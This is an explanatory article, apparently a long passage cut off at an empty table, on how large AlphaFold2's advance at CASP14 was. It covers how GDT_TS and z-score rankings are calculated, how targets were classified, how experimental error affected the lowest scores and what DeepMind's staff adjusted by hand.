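# How large was AlphaFold2's advance at CASP14? Accuracy scores, target sets and years of earlier progress

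## How CASP tests structure predictions and how GDT_TS is calculated

DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, built AlphaFold2 to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14, the 14th round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test of prediction methods that has run every two years since 1994. Overall, AlphaFold2's predictions were far more accurate than any other entrant's. In the organisers' overview of the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) called the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins. The size of the advance depends on how it is measured, so judging it requires some knowledge of what the entrants had to predict and how CASP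 scored their predictions.

### What the entrants have to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred of them, of twenty kinds. After a cell assembles the chain, the chain folds into a particular shape that the protein needs to function. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and the positions of its atoms after folding are its structure. Each amino acid in the chain, or residue, contributes a few atoms to a continuous backbone and has a side chain that sticks out from it. The carbon atom where the side chain joins the backbone is the alpha carbon, written Cα. Each residue has one, so the Cα positions trace the path of the whole chain, and CASP's main score uses only these positions. Distances between atoms are measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart.

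Laboratories determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography, which infers atomic positions from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, by cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) of frozen molecules, or by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), usually on proteins in solution. This work is slow and can fail, whereas protein sequences are easy to obtain from genomes. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that prediction is attractive because the sequence fully specifies the structure, so it should be possible to deduce the structure from the sequence. A prediction, called a model, is a set of atomic coordinates, just like an experimental structure. For most of CASP's history, predictors could dependably build a good model only from a template, an already known structure, usually of a related protein.

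### How a round works

Lupas and colleagues recount that around 1990 researchers reported rapid progress in structure prediction that did not carry over to real applications, and that it became apparent that some successes might have been "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland responded by creating CASP, which tests predictors on structures that nobody outside the originating laboratory can look up. Before each round, the organisers collect proteins whose structures are about to be solved, or are solved but unpublished, and release only the sequences. The assessors are independent of the entrants and see group numbers instead of names (AlphaFold2 was group 427).

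An automatic server, which runs without human intervention, has 72 hours to return its models. Human groups get about three weeks according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, though the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives two weeks for most targets. Human groups can also study the servers' models before submitting their own. For one CASP14 target, a membrane receptor from a heat-loving microbe, Lupas and colleagues found that 11 other groups had submitted coordinates from tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their best prediction, a few with minor changes. The entrants in the results table are therefore not fully independent of one another. DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold2 as a server.

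That receptor also served as a check on the blinding. In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to discuss group 427's results, and Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or found some way to cheat. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for the receptor but had failed for almost a decade to determine its structure from them, so there was no solved structure to leak. The laboratory offered the protein as a target and readily solved the structure using the AlphaFold2 models. This is only one protein, but the result is hard to explain by anything other than a good prediction.

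Each group may submit up to five models per target and marks the one it thinks best as its first model. The others let a group submit alternatives when it is unsure. AlphaFold2's five models of a bacterial kinase, for example, contain two different arrangements of a stretch that is disordered in the experimental structure. Picking the best of the five afterwards uses knowledge that no predictor had at the time. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) therefore ranked groups on first models only in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, while the organisers' chart of progress across all the rounds uses the best model that anyone submitted. CASP's *TS Analysis* gives official rankings for both first models and best models. The choice barely affects the rankings. When Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021) switched from first to best models on the harder targets in *Topology evaluation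 of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, the top five groups kept their places and the sixth and seventh swapped. The choice can still change a score, so two figures for AlphaFold2's accuracy may differ for this reason alone.

CASP assessors divide targets into evaluation units, usually single domains, and score each unit separately. Many protein chains consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less on their own and may be joined by a flexible link. If a model has two domains right but the angle between them wrong, they can't both be aligned with the true structure at once, so a score for the whole chain would be poor. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* describes the rule for the 2022 round: neighbouring domains stay together as one unit if most groups predicted their relative orientation correctly, and become separate units if most groups did not. The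 CASP14 organisers also compared how groups did on single and combined domains before deciding how to divide the targets.

In 2020 laboratories supplied structures of 52 proteins and protein complexes in time. These gave 68 targets for single-chain prediction, which yielded 96 evaluation units. Many CASP14 statistics cover only 92 units because, going by the counts in *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*, four of the 96 were for servers only. In an average over units, a chain that yields three units counts three times. A method can also average well without packing the domains together correctly, which CASP14 assessed separately on ten multidomain targets.

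Every unit belongs to one of four difficulty classes:

- TBM-Easy (TBM stands for template-based modelling) covers units with a straightforward template.
- TBM-Hard covers units where a template exists but is harder to use.
- FM/TBM is the borderline class, in which the only known relatives are remote.
- FM, or free modelling, is the hardest class, with no template detectable from the sequence.

### The GDT_TS calculation

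The score behind most statements about CASP14 is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test total score, which CASP has used since its third round in 1998. It runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here Pd is the percentage of the target's Cα atoms that the model places within d Å of their true positions. P1 is a strict test, while P8 is lenient because 8 Å is about twice the distance between neighbouring residues.

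A model's coordinates have an arbitrary origin and orientation, so a program must rotate and shift the model onto the experimental structure, without bending it, before comparing its positions with the true ones. CASP does this step, called superposition, with Adam Zemla's program LGA, whose documentation describes the procedure. LGA starts with a short stretch of the chain, such as three consecutive residues, and finds the rotation and shift that best fit that stretch. It then lists every Cα pair in the whole protein that lies within the cutoff, refits on that list, drops the pairs that have moved out of range, and repeats until the list stops changing. It does the same from many other starting stretches and keeps the largest set it finds. The search is approximate, so each Pd is an estimate.

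LGA finds the best superposition separately for each cutoff, and the results can be very different. In a sample run from its documentation, on a protein of 72 residues, the program can fit at most 14 residues under the 2 Å cutoff, all at the end of the chain. In that superposition, the typical distance over all 72 residues is more than 25 Å. Under the 8 Å cutoff, the program finds another superposition in which all 72 residues fit. Both results enter the same score. The table compares this run with two invented models, a good one and a weaker one.

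| Model | P1 | P2 | P4 | P8 | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 60 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 85 |
| Weaker model | 20 | 45 | 75 | 95 | 58.75 |
| Sample run | 18.06 | 19.44 | 30.56 | 100 | 42.01 |

For the good model, the sum is 60 + 85 + 95 + 100 = 340, and dividing by four gives a GDT_TS of 85. For the weaker model, the sum is 20 + 45 + 75 + 95 = 235, which gives 58.75.

The formula in effect gives partial credit. A residue within 1 Å meets all four cutoffs and gets full credit. One between 1 and 2 Å meets three and gets three quarters, one between 2 and 4 Å gets half, and one between 4 and 8 Å gets a quarter. This is slightly imprecise because the four superpositions differ. If the good model had 100 residues, 60 would get full credit, 25 three quarters, 10 half and 5 a quarter, which again gives a total of 85. A GDT_TS of 85 therefore only roughly means that "85% of the protein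 is right". In this model, 60% of the residues are within 1 Å and all are within 8 Å.

GDT_TS has two limits that matter for high-scoring models. Moving a residue from 0.9 Å to 0.1 Å from its true position doesn't raise the score, because the residue is already within every distance cutoff. The score also leaves out side-chain positions.

GDT_TS also depends on the number of residues used as the denominator. Proteopedia's *Calculating GDT TS* compares ORF8, a protein of the Covid-19 virus, with a distant structural relative. LGA gives a score of 63.07 over 88 residues. Using all 104 residues of the reference structure as the denominator lowers the score to 53.37. Using the 92 residues in CASP14's evaluation unit for the same protein gives 60.33, about seven points higher.

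Biologists more often quote the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical distance in ångströms between matched atoms. RMSD squares every distance, so a few badly placed residues can dominate the result. If 95 residues out of 100 are each 1 Å off and a loose tail of five is 20 Å off, the RMSD on that superposition is about 4.6 Å, which suggests a poor model, while GDT_TS is 95. Studer, Robin and colleagues (2025) note in *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* that RMSD has largely dropped out of benchmarking because it is so sensitive to outliers and to shifts between domains. For models as accurate as the best ones in CASP14, the two measures agree well enough to convert between them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a GDT_TS of 90 with an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å, and 80 with about 2.5 Å.

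### What the numbers mean, and why 100 is not expected

A score near 20 means a more or less random model. Such models score well above zero because the superposition step aligns whatever parts happen to fit and because 8 Å is a loose cutoff for a compact structure. In LGA's sample run, P8 alone contributes 25 of the 42 points. At around 50, the model usually has the right fold, meaning that the chain takes the correct overall path, although Kinch and colleagues set their threshold for a correct topology at 45. At around 70, the local path of the chain is also right, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct.

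Models become comparable with experiment at a GDT_TS of about 90, though experts place the threshold differently. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count models above 90 as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy, whereas Lupas and colleagues say models are as accurate as those built from experimental data at 95. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, in his post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), associates scores above 90 with correct side chains as well. This association comes from experience with such models, because the formula doesn't measure side chains.

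A GDT_TS of 100 is highly unlikely even for a perfect method, because the experimental structure used for comparison has errors and peculiarities. In CASP14 the average score of the best models fell as the resolution of the X-ray structures got worse, and it was lower again for cryo-EM structures. One target solved by NMR was a moving protein, so a single set of coordinates could not represent it. For another NMR target, the best models fitted the raw measurements better than the official structure did. Pereira and colleagues found four evaluation units for which the entrants' models tended to have more plausible backbone geometry than the experimental structure. For at least one of these, the laboratory had submitted a structure it had not finished refining.

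Even an accurate experiment may show a shape that the protein takes only when it touches other molecules. In a crystal, molecules press against their neighbours, and the contacts can bend loops. Daniel Rigden, another CASP14 assessor, examined seven targets on which the best models differed from experiment in small regions. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 were close to such contacts. The entrants had no information about the crystal, so they could not have predicted its effects. AlphaFold2 scored 87.0 on ORF8, and the residues it placed less well are mostly where two copies of the protein touch in the crystal. Kinch and colleagues suggest that 87 was close to the highest score any method could reach without modelling those contacts. In an extreme case, every group had to predict a subunit of the bacterial flagellum in isolation, although its fold interlocks with its neighbours in a 52-part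 assembly.

The organisers estimate the practical ceiling from a chart that plots the best GDT_TS on every target against the target's difficulty, with a trend line for each round. The lines for earlier rounds start at about 90 for the easiest targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues take this as approximately the limit to expect. This estimate is rough, because earlier methods may have stopped at 90 partly through their own shortcomings, and the CASP14 line starts at about 95. The ceiling may well be lower for the hardest targets, because their experimental structures are worse. The structures of 90% of TBM-Easy targets come from high-resolution X-ray data, while those of most FM targets come from low-resolution X-ray, cryo-EM or NMR data. A gap of a few points between the classes may therefore be due as much to the experimental data as to the predictions.

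### Four choices behind any figure

The measured size of AlphaFold2's advance depends on the score used. The two invented models above differ by 26 points on GDT_TS, but by 40 on P1 alone and only 5 on P8 alone. Stricter variants such as GDT_HA, which halves each cutoff, and scores that don't require superposition, such as lDDT, reflect different parts of the difference. The measured size also depends on the highest score assumed to be achievable. If that is 100, the good model removes 64% of the weaker one's shortfall. If it is 90, the good model removes 84%.

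AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 over all domains and 87.0 over the free-modelling domains. The lower score does not mean a smaller advance, because earlier methods had left far more room for improvement on the hard targets than on those with a good template.

The size of AlphaFold2's advance also depends on whether it is compared with the other entrants of 2020 or with the best results of 2018. Pereira and colleagues report that the second-best method at CASP14 outperformed the best method at CASP13, which was the 2018 AlphaFold, an earlier and different DeepMind system. A comparison with the 2020 field therefore measures only what AlphaFold2 added beyond two years of general progress, while a comparison with 2018 includes that progress but involves a different set of proteins. According to AlQuraishi, the CASP14 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds.

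Whether the gain counts as fast or slow depends on which earlier trend in CASP's history is used as the baseline. According to Lupas and colleagues, progress largely stalled from CASP5 in 2002 until CASP12 in 2016. It then jumped on the hard targets in 2018. A trend line that gives weight to 2018 has a larger yearly gain than one drawn through the flat years. A result 20 points above the trend would equal 20 years of earlier progress at one point a year, or four years at five points a year.

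## AlphaFold2's GDT_TS on all targets and on the hardest ones

DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of 30 November, reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 over the free-modelling ones. According to the announcement, the overall median corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.6 Å, roughly the width of an atom.

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS of 92.4 is for all targets, though accounts of CASP14 often give 92 as the score on the hardest proteins. The abstract of DeepMind's own paper on the round, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), makes the mistake easy. It gives the median and adds in the same sentence that CASP had never seen this level of average accuracy, "especially on the more difficult Free Modeling targets". The assessors' results show that 92.4 can't be the free-modelling (FM) median. About 30% of FM units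 had a best model above 90 and about 75% had one at 80 or higher, so the median must lie between 80 and 90. AlphaFold2's highest-scoring first model on any FM unit, for target T1049, reached 93.1, so a median of 92.4 would require about half the FM units to score between 92.4 and 93.1.

### Medians, means and counts

Unlike the median, the mean falls when the worst models get worse, and AlphaFold2's mean is several points lower than its median. Jumper and colleagues calculated means over 92 evaluation units, while Kinch and colleagues give a mean for the 38 difficult units, 23 FM and 15 FM/TBM.

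| Units | Statistic | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| All | Median | 92.4 |
| All | Mean of all five models | 87.32 |
| All | Mean of first models | 88.01 |
| All | Mean of best models | 88.81 |
| FM and FM/TBM | Mean of first models | 84.6 |
| FM only | Median of best models | 87.0 |

The mean (88.01) is lower than the median (92.4) because GDT_TS stops at 100, so no unit can score more than 7.6 points above the median, but a failed model can score far below it. AlphaFold2 scored about 45 on target T1029 and 50.5 on T1047s1. If it had scored 92.4 on both, the mean would be about one point higher. Much of the remaining gap comes from units with good but not excellent models. Taking the best of AlphaFold2's five models for each unit, 58 of the 92 units scored above 90 and another 29 scored between 70 and 90.

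The mean for best models is only 0.8 points higher than the mean for first models, so the choice between them matters little here. DeepMind ranked the five models by AlphaFold2's own estimate of their accuracy, which raised the mean by 0.69 points over an average submission. Jumper and colleagues say this is 86% of the gain that ranking could achieve, but the share is about 46% when calculated from their own means. A perfect ranking would have reached 88.81, which is 1.49 points above the average submission.

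AlphaFold2's first models scored above 70 on 33 of the 38 difficult units, above 80 on 29 and above 90 on 14 (37%, compared with 63% of all units). The two means in the table imply that the other 54 units, all template-based, averaged about 90.4, nearly six points more than the difficult ones.

Four of the five difficult units on which the first model did not reach 70 are short, at 76 to 125 residues. The fifth is T1047s1. Kinch and colleagues found no correlation between AlphaFold2's score and the length of the unit. Of the 15 difficult units with more than 150 residues, AlphaFold2 scored above 70 on 14 and above 80 on 12. It scored 84.5 on one of them, a 276-residue piece of a viral enzyme. In 2018 the best models of difficult targets came close to atomic detail only on small proteins.

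### How the score falls with difficulty

The organisers' chart of best scores against target difficulty shows the same decline without dividing the targets into classes. The CASP14 trend line falls from a GDT_TS of about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. It uses the best model from any group, but that was AlphaFold2's for all but four targets, so the line mostly describes AlphaFold2. Three targets with very low scores, T1027, T1029 and T1047s1, lower the line at the hard end. In every earlier round the line fell much more steeply.

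Kryshtafovych and colleagues also plotted, for each class, the share of units that reached a given score. The best model for every TBM-Easy unit scored at least 90, and many scored above 95. The FM curve is somewhat lower. They conclude that a template now brings only a minor benefit, and that the four difficulty classes have lost most of their relevance.

Besides templates, predictors use the sequences of related proteins. Residues that touch each other tend to change together in evolution, so an alignment of many such sequences contains clues about which parts of the chain are close together. In 2016 and 2018 the best models of FM targets became less accurate as the alignments became shallower, meaning that they held fewer distinct sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no such decline in 2020, but their set was small. When DeepMind tested AlphaFold2 on a much larger set, accuracy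 fell on alignments of fewer than about 30 sequences. Many models made from these shallow alignments were still highly accurate, including some made from a single sequence.

### How assessors decide what is hard

The comparison between easy and hard targets is reliable only if the targets were classified well. Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) explain the classification in *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment*. The assessors plotted each unit on two axes. One combined two measures of the available templates: how clearly a search with the target's sequence finds one, and how closely the most similar known structure resembles the target. The other was the average GDT_TS of the top 20 servers. For units near a boundary, the assessors also considered measures such as the share of server models with a declared template and the variety of related sequences. They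 classified 27 units as TBM-Easy, 31 as TBM-Hard, 15 as FM/TBM and 23 as FM.

A unit could therefore count as hard partly because the servers of 2020 did badly on it. Some targets without a recognisable template were easier than expected because their helices and strands have a simple arrangement. Many viral proteins have known relatives but have diverged so far from them that they were harder than other targets with relatives. AlphaFold2 was not a server, so its success could not move a target into an easier class. But the meaning of "free modelling" varies slightly between rounds, because the servers improve and the assessors use their judgement. For CASP15 the organisers automated the procedure, trying to reproduce earlier assignments that had involved significant manual input, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*.

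The "difficult" label also covers proteins with known relatives. Of the 38 difficult units, 48% had a distantly related protein of known structure, 26% had only an unrelated protein with a similar arrangement, and 26% had a new fold. This is compatible with the definition of free modelling, but it raises the question of whether AlphaFold2 did well by finding relatives that the assessors' searches had missed.

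Simply copying the structure of a related protein can't explain AlphaFold2's scores. Kinch and colleagues compared each target with the most similar structure already known, using a version of the score that ignores the sequence. That structure rarely scored above 50, and AlphaFold2's first model was closer to the target on all 38 units. On T1037, a unit of 404 residues, the closest known structure scored 15.3 and AlphaFold2 scored 92.7. The comparison doesn't rule out that AlphaFold2 learned something general from distantly related proteins during training.

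### Where one unit ends and the next begins

The assessors also used other groups' performance to decide whether to score a protein whole or in parts. The bacterial kinase T1053 has two domains. A sequence search can find templates for the first, but the second, a bundle of helices, has none. Most groups modelled the separate domains better than the whole protein, so the assessors split it into two units. AlphaFold2 didn't need the split, because its model scored 89.4 on the combined 576 residues. The main results leave out this combined score, which is one of the clearest signs of how far ahead AlphaFold2 was.

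Splitting a target into separately scored units could also hide an error. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, describe AlphaFold2's model of T1096, a subunit of a viral enzyme. The model's two domains scored 83.6 and 78.8, but the linker between them was wrong, so the domains point in the wrong directions relative to each other.

On T1061, part of the tail of a virus that infects bacteria, the assessors merged four domains into one unit because one of them sits in the middle of another's sequence. The best score from any group was 77.1 on that unit, but 88.0 and 89.6 when the assessors scored the same domains in two parts. The choice of boundary changed the best score by more than ten points, about as much as the trend line falls from easy targets to hard ones. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a difference of two or three points between classes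 means little.

The number of units varies between papers too. Laboratories offered 84 targets. The organisers cancelled 14, mostly because no structure arrived in time, and handled two separately. The remaining 68 yielded 96 units, or 92 without the server-only ones. *Improving protein structure prediction using templates and sequence embedding* uses 91, the number with publicly available structures. A count of 97 units matches none of these totals. In the organisers' overview, 97 is the number of research groups that took part. The free-modelling median is the same with 92 or 96 units, because the four server-only units are all template-based.

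### Experimental error and the lowest scores

Hard targets also tended to have worse experimental structures, because well-studied protein families tend to yield good crystals and also have the most templates. The worse structures may explain part of AlphaFold2's lower scores on hard targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore leave open whether AlphaFold2 does better with a template or only seems to because the experimental structures are better.

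The organisers found lower average scores against cryo-EM structures, but Cragnolini and colleagues, who assessed the cryo-EM targets separately, state that models of them were as accurate as models of X-ray targets. Their detailed results concern the ranking of groups and the fit of models to the cryo-EM maps, so the organisers' averages are more direct evidence of how accuracy compared between the two kinds of target.

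Cragnolini and colleagues show that a cryo-EM structure need not be the best possible model. In AlphaFold2's model of T1099, a protein from a duck virus, two helices were about 2 Å out of place. After the assessors used a program to adjust the model to the cryo-EM map, the model fitted the map slightly better than the laboratory's structure did (0.83 against 0.79, where 1 is a perfect fit).

Looking only at hard targets with excellent data helps separate the two factors. Kinch and colleagues list AlphaFold2's scores on seven difficult units with X-ray structures at a resolution of about 2 Å or better. The three FM/TBM units scored between 95.3 and 98.5, averaging 97.0, and the four FM units scored between 87.0 and 93.1, averaging 89.7. Poor resolution can't explain this gap of about seven points. However, the sample is very small, and crystal contacts affected at least two of the four FM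 units. One was the coronavirus protein ORF8, and the other has a helix at one end that touches a neighbouring molecule, which no group predicted. Low-resolution data probably doesn't fully explain the gap between classes, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

The three lowest points on the organisers' chart had different causes. Two of them, T1029 and T1027, are NMR structures. NMR gives a spectrum with a peak for each pair of hydrogen atoms that are close together, and researchers look for structures that fit these distances. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares both the laboratory's structure and the predictions with the original data. Its measure of fit is 0 for a chain that rotates freely and 1 for the best fit the data allow. An accurate model usually scores above 0.6.

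T1029 is a 125-residue protein that a cyanobacterium uses to regulate biofilm formation. Over the well-defined residues, AlphaFold2's models had a GDT_TS of 46 to 47 against the laboratory's structure, which corresponds to an RMSD of about 7 Å. But the laboratory's structure fitted the data poorly, with scores of 0.19 to 0.27, and more than half of the models submitted to CASP14 fitted better. The laboratory had used only peaks that it could assign with little ambiguity, and its peak lists omitted many of the peaks in the spectra.

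The team, which included members of the original laboratory, re-examined the spectra and produced a fuller list of peaks. They used AlphaFold2's models as a starting point for working out which atoms had caused each peak. With these assignments, they calculated a new structure from an extended chain. Its fit to the data was 0.66 to 0.69, and AlphaFold2's models had a GDT_TS of 89 to 90 against it.

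Some of this agreement could be circular, since AlphaFold2's models guided the reanalysis, but most of it probably isn't. The new structure isn't a copy of the models, and it fits the peaks slightly better than they do. It also fits another type of NMR measurement, which depends on bond directions, better than the old structure did. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* adds a test that doesn't use the peaks, comparing how rigid each part of a structure should be with how rigid it is according to the NMR data. On this test, 51% of the predictions for T1029 beat the best of the laboratory's original models. The original structure was clearly inaccurate, so AlphaFold2's official score of about 45 is weak evidence of its model's accuracy.

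Replacing that score with 89 would raise AlphaFold2's mean by about 0.5 points over the 92 units and by about 1.2 points over the 38 difficult ones. The correction is rough because Huang and colleagues calculated the 89 over only the well-defined residues, not the whole unit. The free-modelling median would rise to the next higher score among the 23 units.

AlphaFold2's low score on T1027 is more deserved. The protein is a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, and parts of it move so much that CASP removed the most flexible regions before scoring. AlphaFold2's models had a GDT_TS of 66 to 67 over the well-defined residues. In the NMR structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in a pocket in the protein's core. AlphaFold2 filled that pocket with a helix from the end of the chain, a region that is at least partly disordered in the experiment.

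This time the laboratory's structure fitted the data better, at 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.58 for AlphaFold2's best model. A few peaks make sense only if the end of the chain sometimes occupies the pocket, so AlphaFold2 may have predicted a rare form of the protein, as Jumper and colleagues suggest. Huang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs more data. Even if it is right, AlphaFold2 did not predict the form the protein usually takes.

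T1047s1 is the flagellum subunit that entrants had to model without its interlocking neighbours. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that its low score is in this sense not a computational failure. But the interlocking loop explains only part of the low score. When Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold2's model with a version of the target in which that loop belongs to the same chain, the GDT_TS rose only from 50.5 to 59.7. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold2 also predicted a very long sheet of strands but put it at the wrong angle to the rest of the domain and gave it the wrong curl. They speculate that the missing neighbours caused this too.

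Of the three lowest scores, one is due mainly to an experimental error, one mainly to a prediction error on a moving protein, and one to both missing information and a badly placed sheet. Removing all three from AlphaFold2's average would overstate its accuracy.

### What DeepMind's staff added by hand

AlphaFold2 took part in CASP14 as a human group, so DeepMind's researchers could adjust its predictions. For almost all targets, they submitted the automated system's output. Jumper and colleagues estimate that manual interventions on three proteins raised the mean GDT_TS of first models by 1.14 points over all units. Without those interventions, the mean would have been about 86.9.

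Much of this gain came from a viral enzyme of 2,180 residues, which the organisers had split into nine targets before the round began. Searches with the short sequences of some pieces found few related sequences. A search with the full sequence found more, but when AlphaFold2 predicted the whole chain at once, parts of the model collapsed or failed to fold. The researchers therefore searched with the full sequence, cut out each piece's part of the alignment and predicted the pieces separately. They then used some of these predictions as templates for a model of the whole chain. The average GDT_TS of the nine pieces was 67.4 when AlphaFold2 predicted each from its own sequence, 76.7 when it predicted the whole chain directly and 85.4 in the submitted version. One piece's score rose from 16.6 to 83.3.

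The first search for ORF8 found only 19 sequences. The researchers tried other databases, found five more, and ran an experimental version of AlphaFold2 many times to get a range of models. They chose among these mainly by the system's confidence estimate. The third protein, T1024, moves substances across a cell membrane and switches between an inward-facing and an outward-facing shape. AlphaFold2's first five models all showed the same shape, so the researchers made it produce the other by reducing the alignment and selecting different templates. This raised the best score on the whole chain from 60.8 to 79.3. The higher score hardly affected the main results, because CASP scored the two domains separately and AlphaFold2 had already predicted both correctly.

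None of these steps used the experimental structures, which nobody at DeepMind had. But they relied on expert judgement, so the CASP14 scores are not purely those of an automatic program. During the round, DeepMind retrained the system on longer stretches of protein, which largely fixed the problem with long chains. It later ran this final version on all the targets without intervention, and the submitted first models scored on average only 0.01 points higher than the rerun's. The rerun was DeepMind's own test, not part of the blind assessment, but it suggests that the automatic system could reach the same accuracy by the end of the round.

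## How far AlphaFold2 was ahead of the second-best group

AlphaFold2's mean GDT_TS of 88 measures the accuracy of its models but not its lead over other groups, since every group scores high on an easy target. CASP therefore ranks groups using z-scores. A model's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for that target. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.

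### How the ranking works

For each evaluation unit, CASP goes through four steps:

1. It takes every group's first model, subtracts the average score from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation.
2. It removes the models with a z-score below −2.
3. It recalculates the average, the standard deviation and the z-scores from the models that remain.
4. It gives any model that is still below −2 a z-score of exactly −2.

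It then adds up each group's z-scores over all units.

Suppose ten groups score 90, 70, 60, 60, 55, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 5 on a target. The average is 54.5 and the standard deviation is 20.2, so the best model has a z-score of 1.76 and the worst has −2.45. CASP drops the worst model and recalculates from the other nine, which have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12.2. This raises the best model's z-score to 2.45. The dropped model would now be at about −4.5, but it counts as −2. Without these steps, a few broken models would widen the spread and hide the differences between the good ones.

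A missing model also counts as −2. A group called FOLDYNE submitted a model for only one of the 92 units and got a z-score of 0.73. The other 91 units counted as −2 each, so its total is −181.3. CASP also publishes totals with a floor of 0 instead of −2, so that poor and missing models don't lower a group's total.

### The lead in z-scores

AlphaFold2's GDT_TS z-scores add up to 244.0 over the 92 units. The runner-up, BAKER, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, has 90.8. Jumper and colleagues give the same totals but write the cutoff as ">2.0", which would mean that only z-scores above 2 count. CASP's table shows that the minus sign is missing, because it lists BAKER's total as 90.8 in the column headed "> −2.0" and 92.1 in the column headed "> 0.0".

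AlphaFold2's totals in the two columns are both 244.0 and agree to four decimal places. It therefore never had a negative z-score, so its first model was at least as good as the average on every unit, including the ones it did badly on.

Other assessments used different targets and formulas:

| Ranking | AlphaFold2 | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 92 units, GDT_TS, sum | 244.0 | 90.8 | 2.7 |
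| All 92 units, GDT_TS, average | 2.65 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| 38 difficult units, combined score, average | 2.51 | 1.02 | 2.5 |
| High-accuracy assessment, combined score, median | 2.2 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Placement of domains, combined score, sum | 33.3 | 14.4 | 2.3 |

For the difficult units, Kinch and colleagues added GDT_TS to a score for the overall arrangement of the fold and a score from MolProbity, which checks whether a model is physically plausible. They gave MolProbity a weight of only 0.1 because the rankings could change drastically when it made up half the total (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment*, conference slides).

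Pereira and colleagues, who carried out the high-accuracy assessment, combined nine measures and set negative z-scores to zero to avoid punishing groups for trying new methods. They ranked groups by the median because a sum depends on how many targets a group attempted, and one lucky success can inflate it. The last row of the table comes from CASP's separate ranking of how well groups positioned domains relative to each other. AlphaFold2 has no score for one target in that ranking, and its total would be 35.3 without the resulting two-point penalty.

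AlphaFold2 is first in all of these rankings, but the order of the other entries varies. Kinch and colleagues tried 25 scoring schemes on the difficult units, and the same seven entries ranked highest in 20 of them. After AlphaFold2 came BAKER and BAKER-experimental, then FEIG-R2, then three entries from Yang Zhang's laboratory, two of them automatic servers (QUARK and Zhang-Server). FEIG-R2 refined Zhang-Server's models, so all six runners-up relied on predictions from two laboratories.

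Which server was best depends on the assessment. Kinch and colleagues put QUARK first among the servers, while Pereira and colleagues chose Baker-RosettaServer, which was fourth overall in their ranking. In CASP's GDT_TS totals with a floor of 0, QUARK is eighth and Baker-RosettaServer is 18th.

### Why a z-score ratio is not an accuracy ratio

AlphaFold2's score of 244.0 was 2.7 times BAKER's 90.8, but that does not mean AlphaFold2 was 2.7 times as accurate. A z-score of zero represents the average entrant, not a worthless model, so the ratio depends on how good the average entrant is.

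Take two models that score 90 and 70 on the same target. The table shows their z-scores in two invented fields of competitors.

| Field average | Standard deviation | z-score of the 90 | z-score of the 70 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 8 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.0 |

Both rows show the same two models, which are 20 points apart, with the better one scoring 1.29 times as high as the other. But the ratio of their z-scores is 3.0 in the stronger field and 1.8 in the weaker one. If the models score a and b and the field's average is m, this ratio is (a − m) / (b − m), so it depends on the average but not on the standard deviation. With a field average of 69, the ratio would be 21. If a dozen weak groups joined the competition, the average and the ratio would both fall, even with no change to either model.

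The same gap in accuracy can also produce different gaps in z-score. The 20-point gap is 1.33 standard deviations in the weaker field and 2.5 in the stronger one. *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates*, which describes the methods of another CASP14 entrant, notes when discussing that entrant's placing that a z-score reflects a method's position relative to others, not its accuracy.

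According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, AlphaFold2's z-scores were between two and three times those of the next groups, depending on the class of target. Some of this variation may come from how well the average entrant did on each class. In *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, the assessors Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann reported that AlphaFold2's lead grew with the difficulty of the target. The averages in the first table, 2.65 on all units and 2.51 on difficult ones, don't contradict this, because they come from different formulas and can't be compared.

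### The lead in GDT_TS

GDT_TS has a fixed scale, so it gives a better idea of the size of the lead. Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold2's first models on the 38 difficult units with the best of the rest, a composite that uses the highest-scoring first model from any other group for each unit. They also give an average for the best servers and cite an average for the top models on difficult targets in 2018.

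| Models of difficult targets | Mean GDT_TS |
|---|---|
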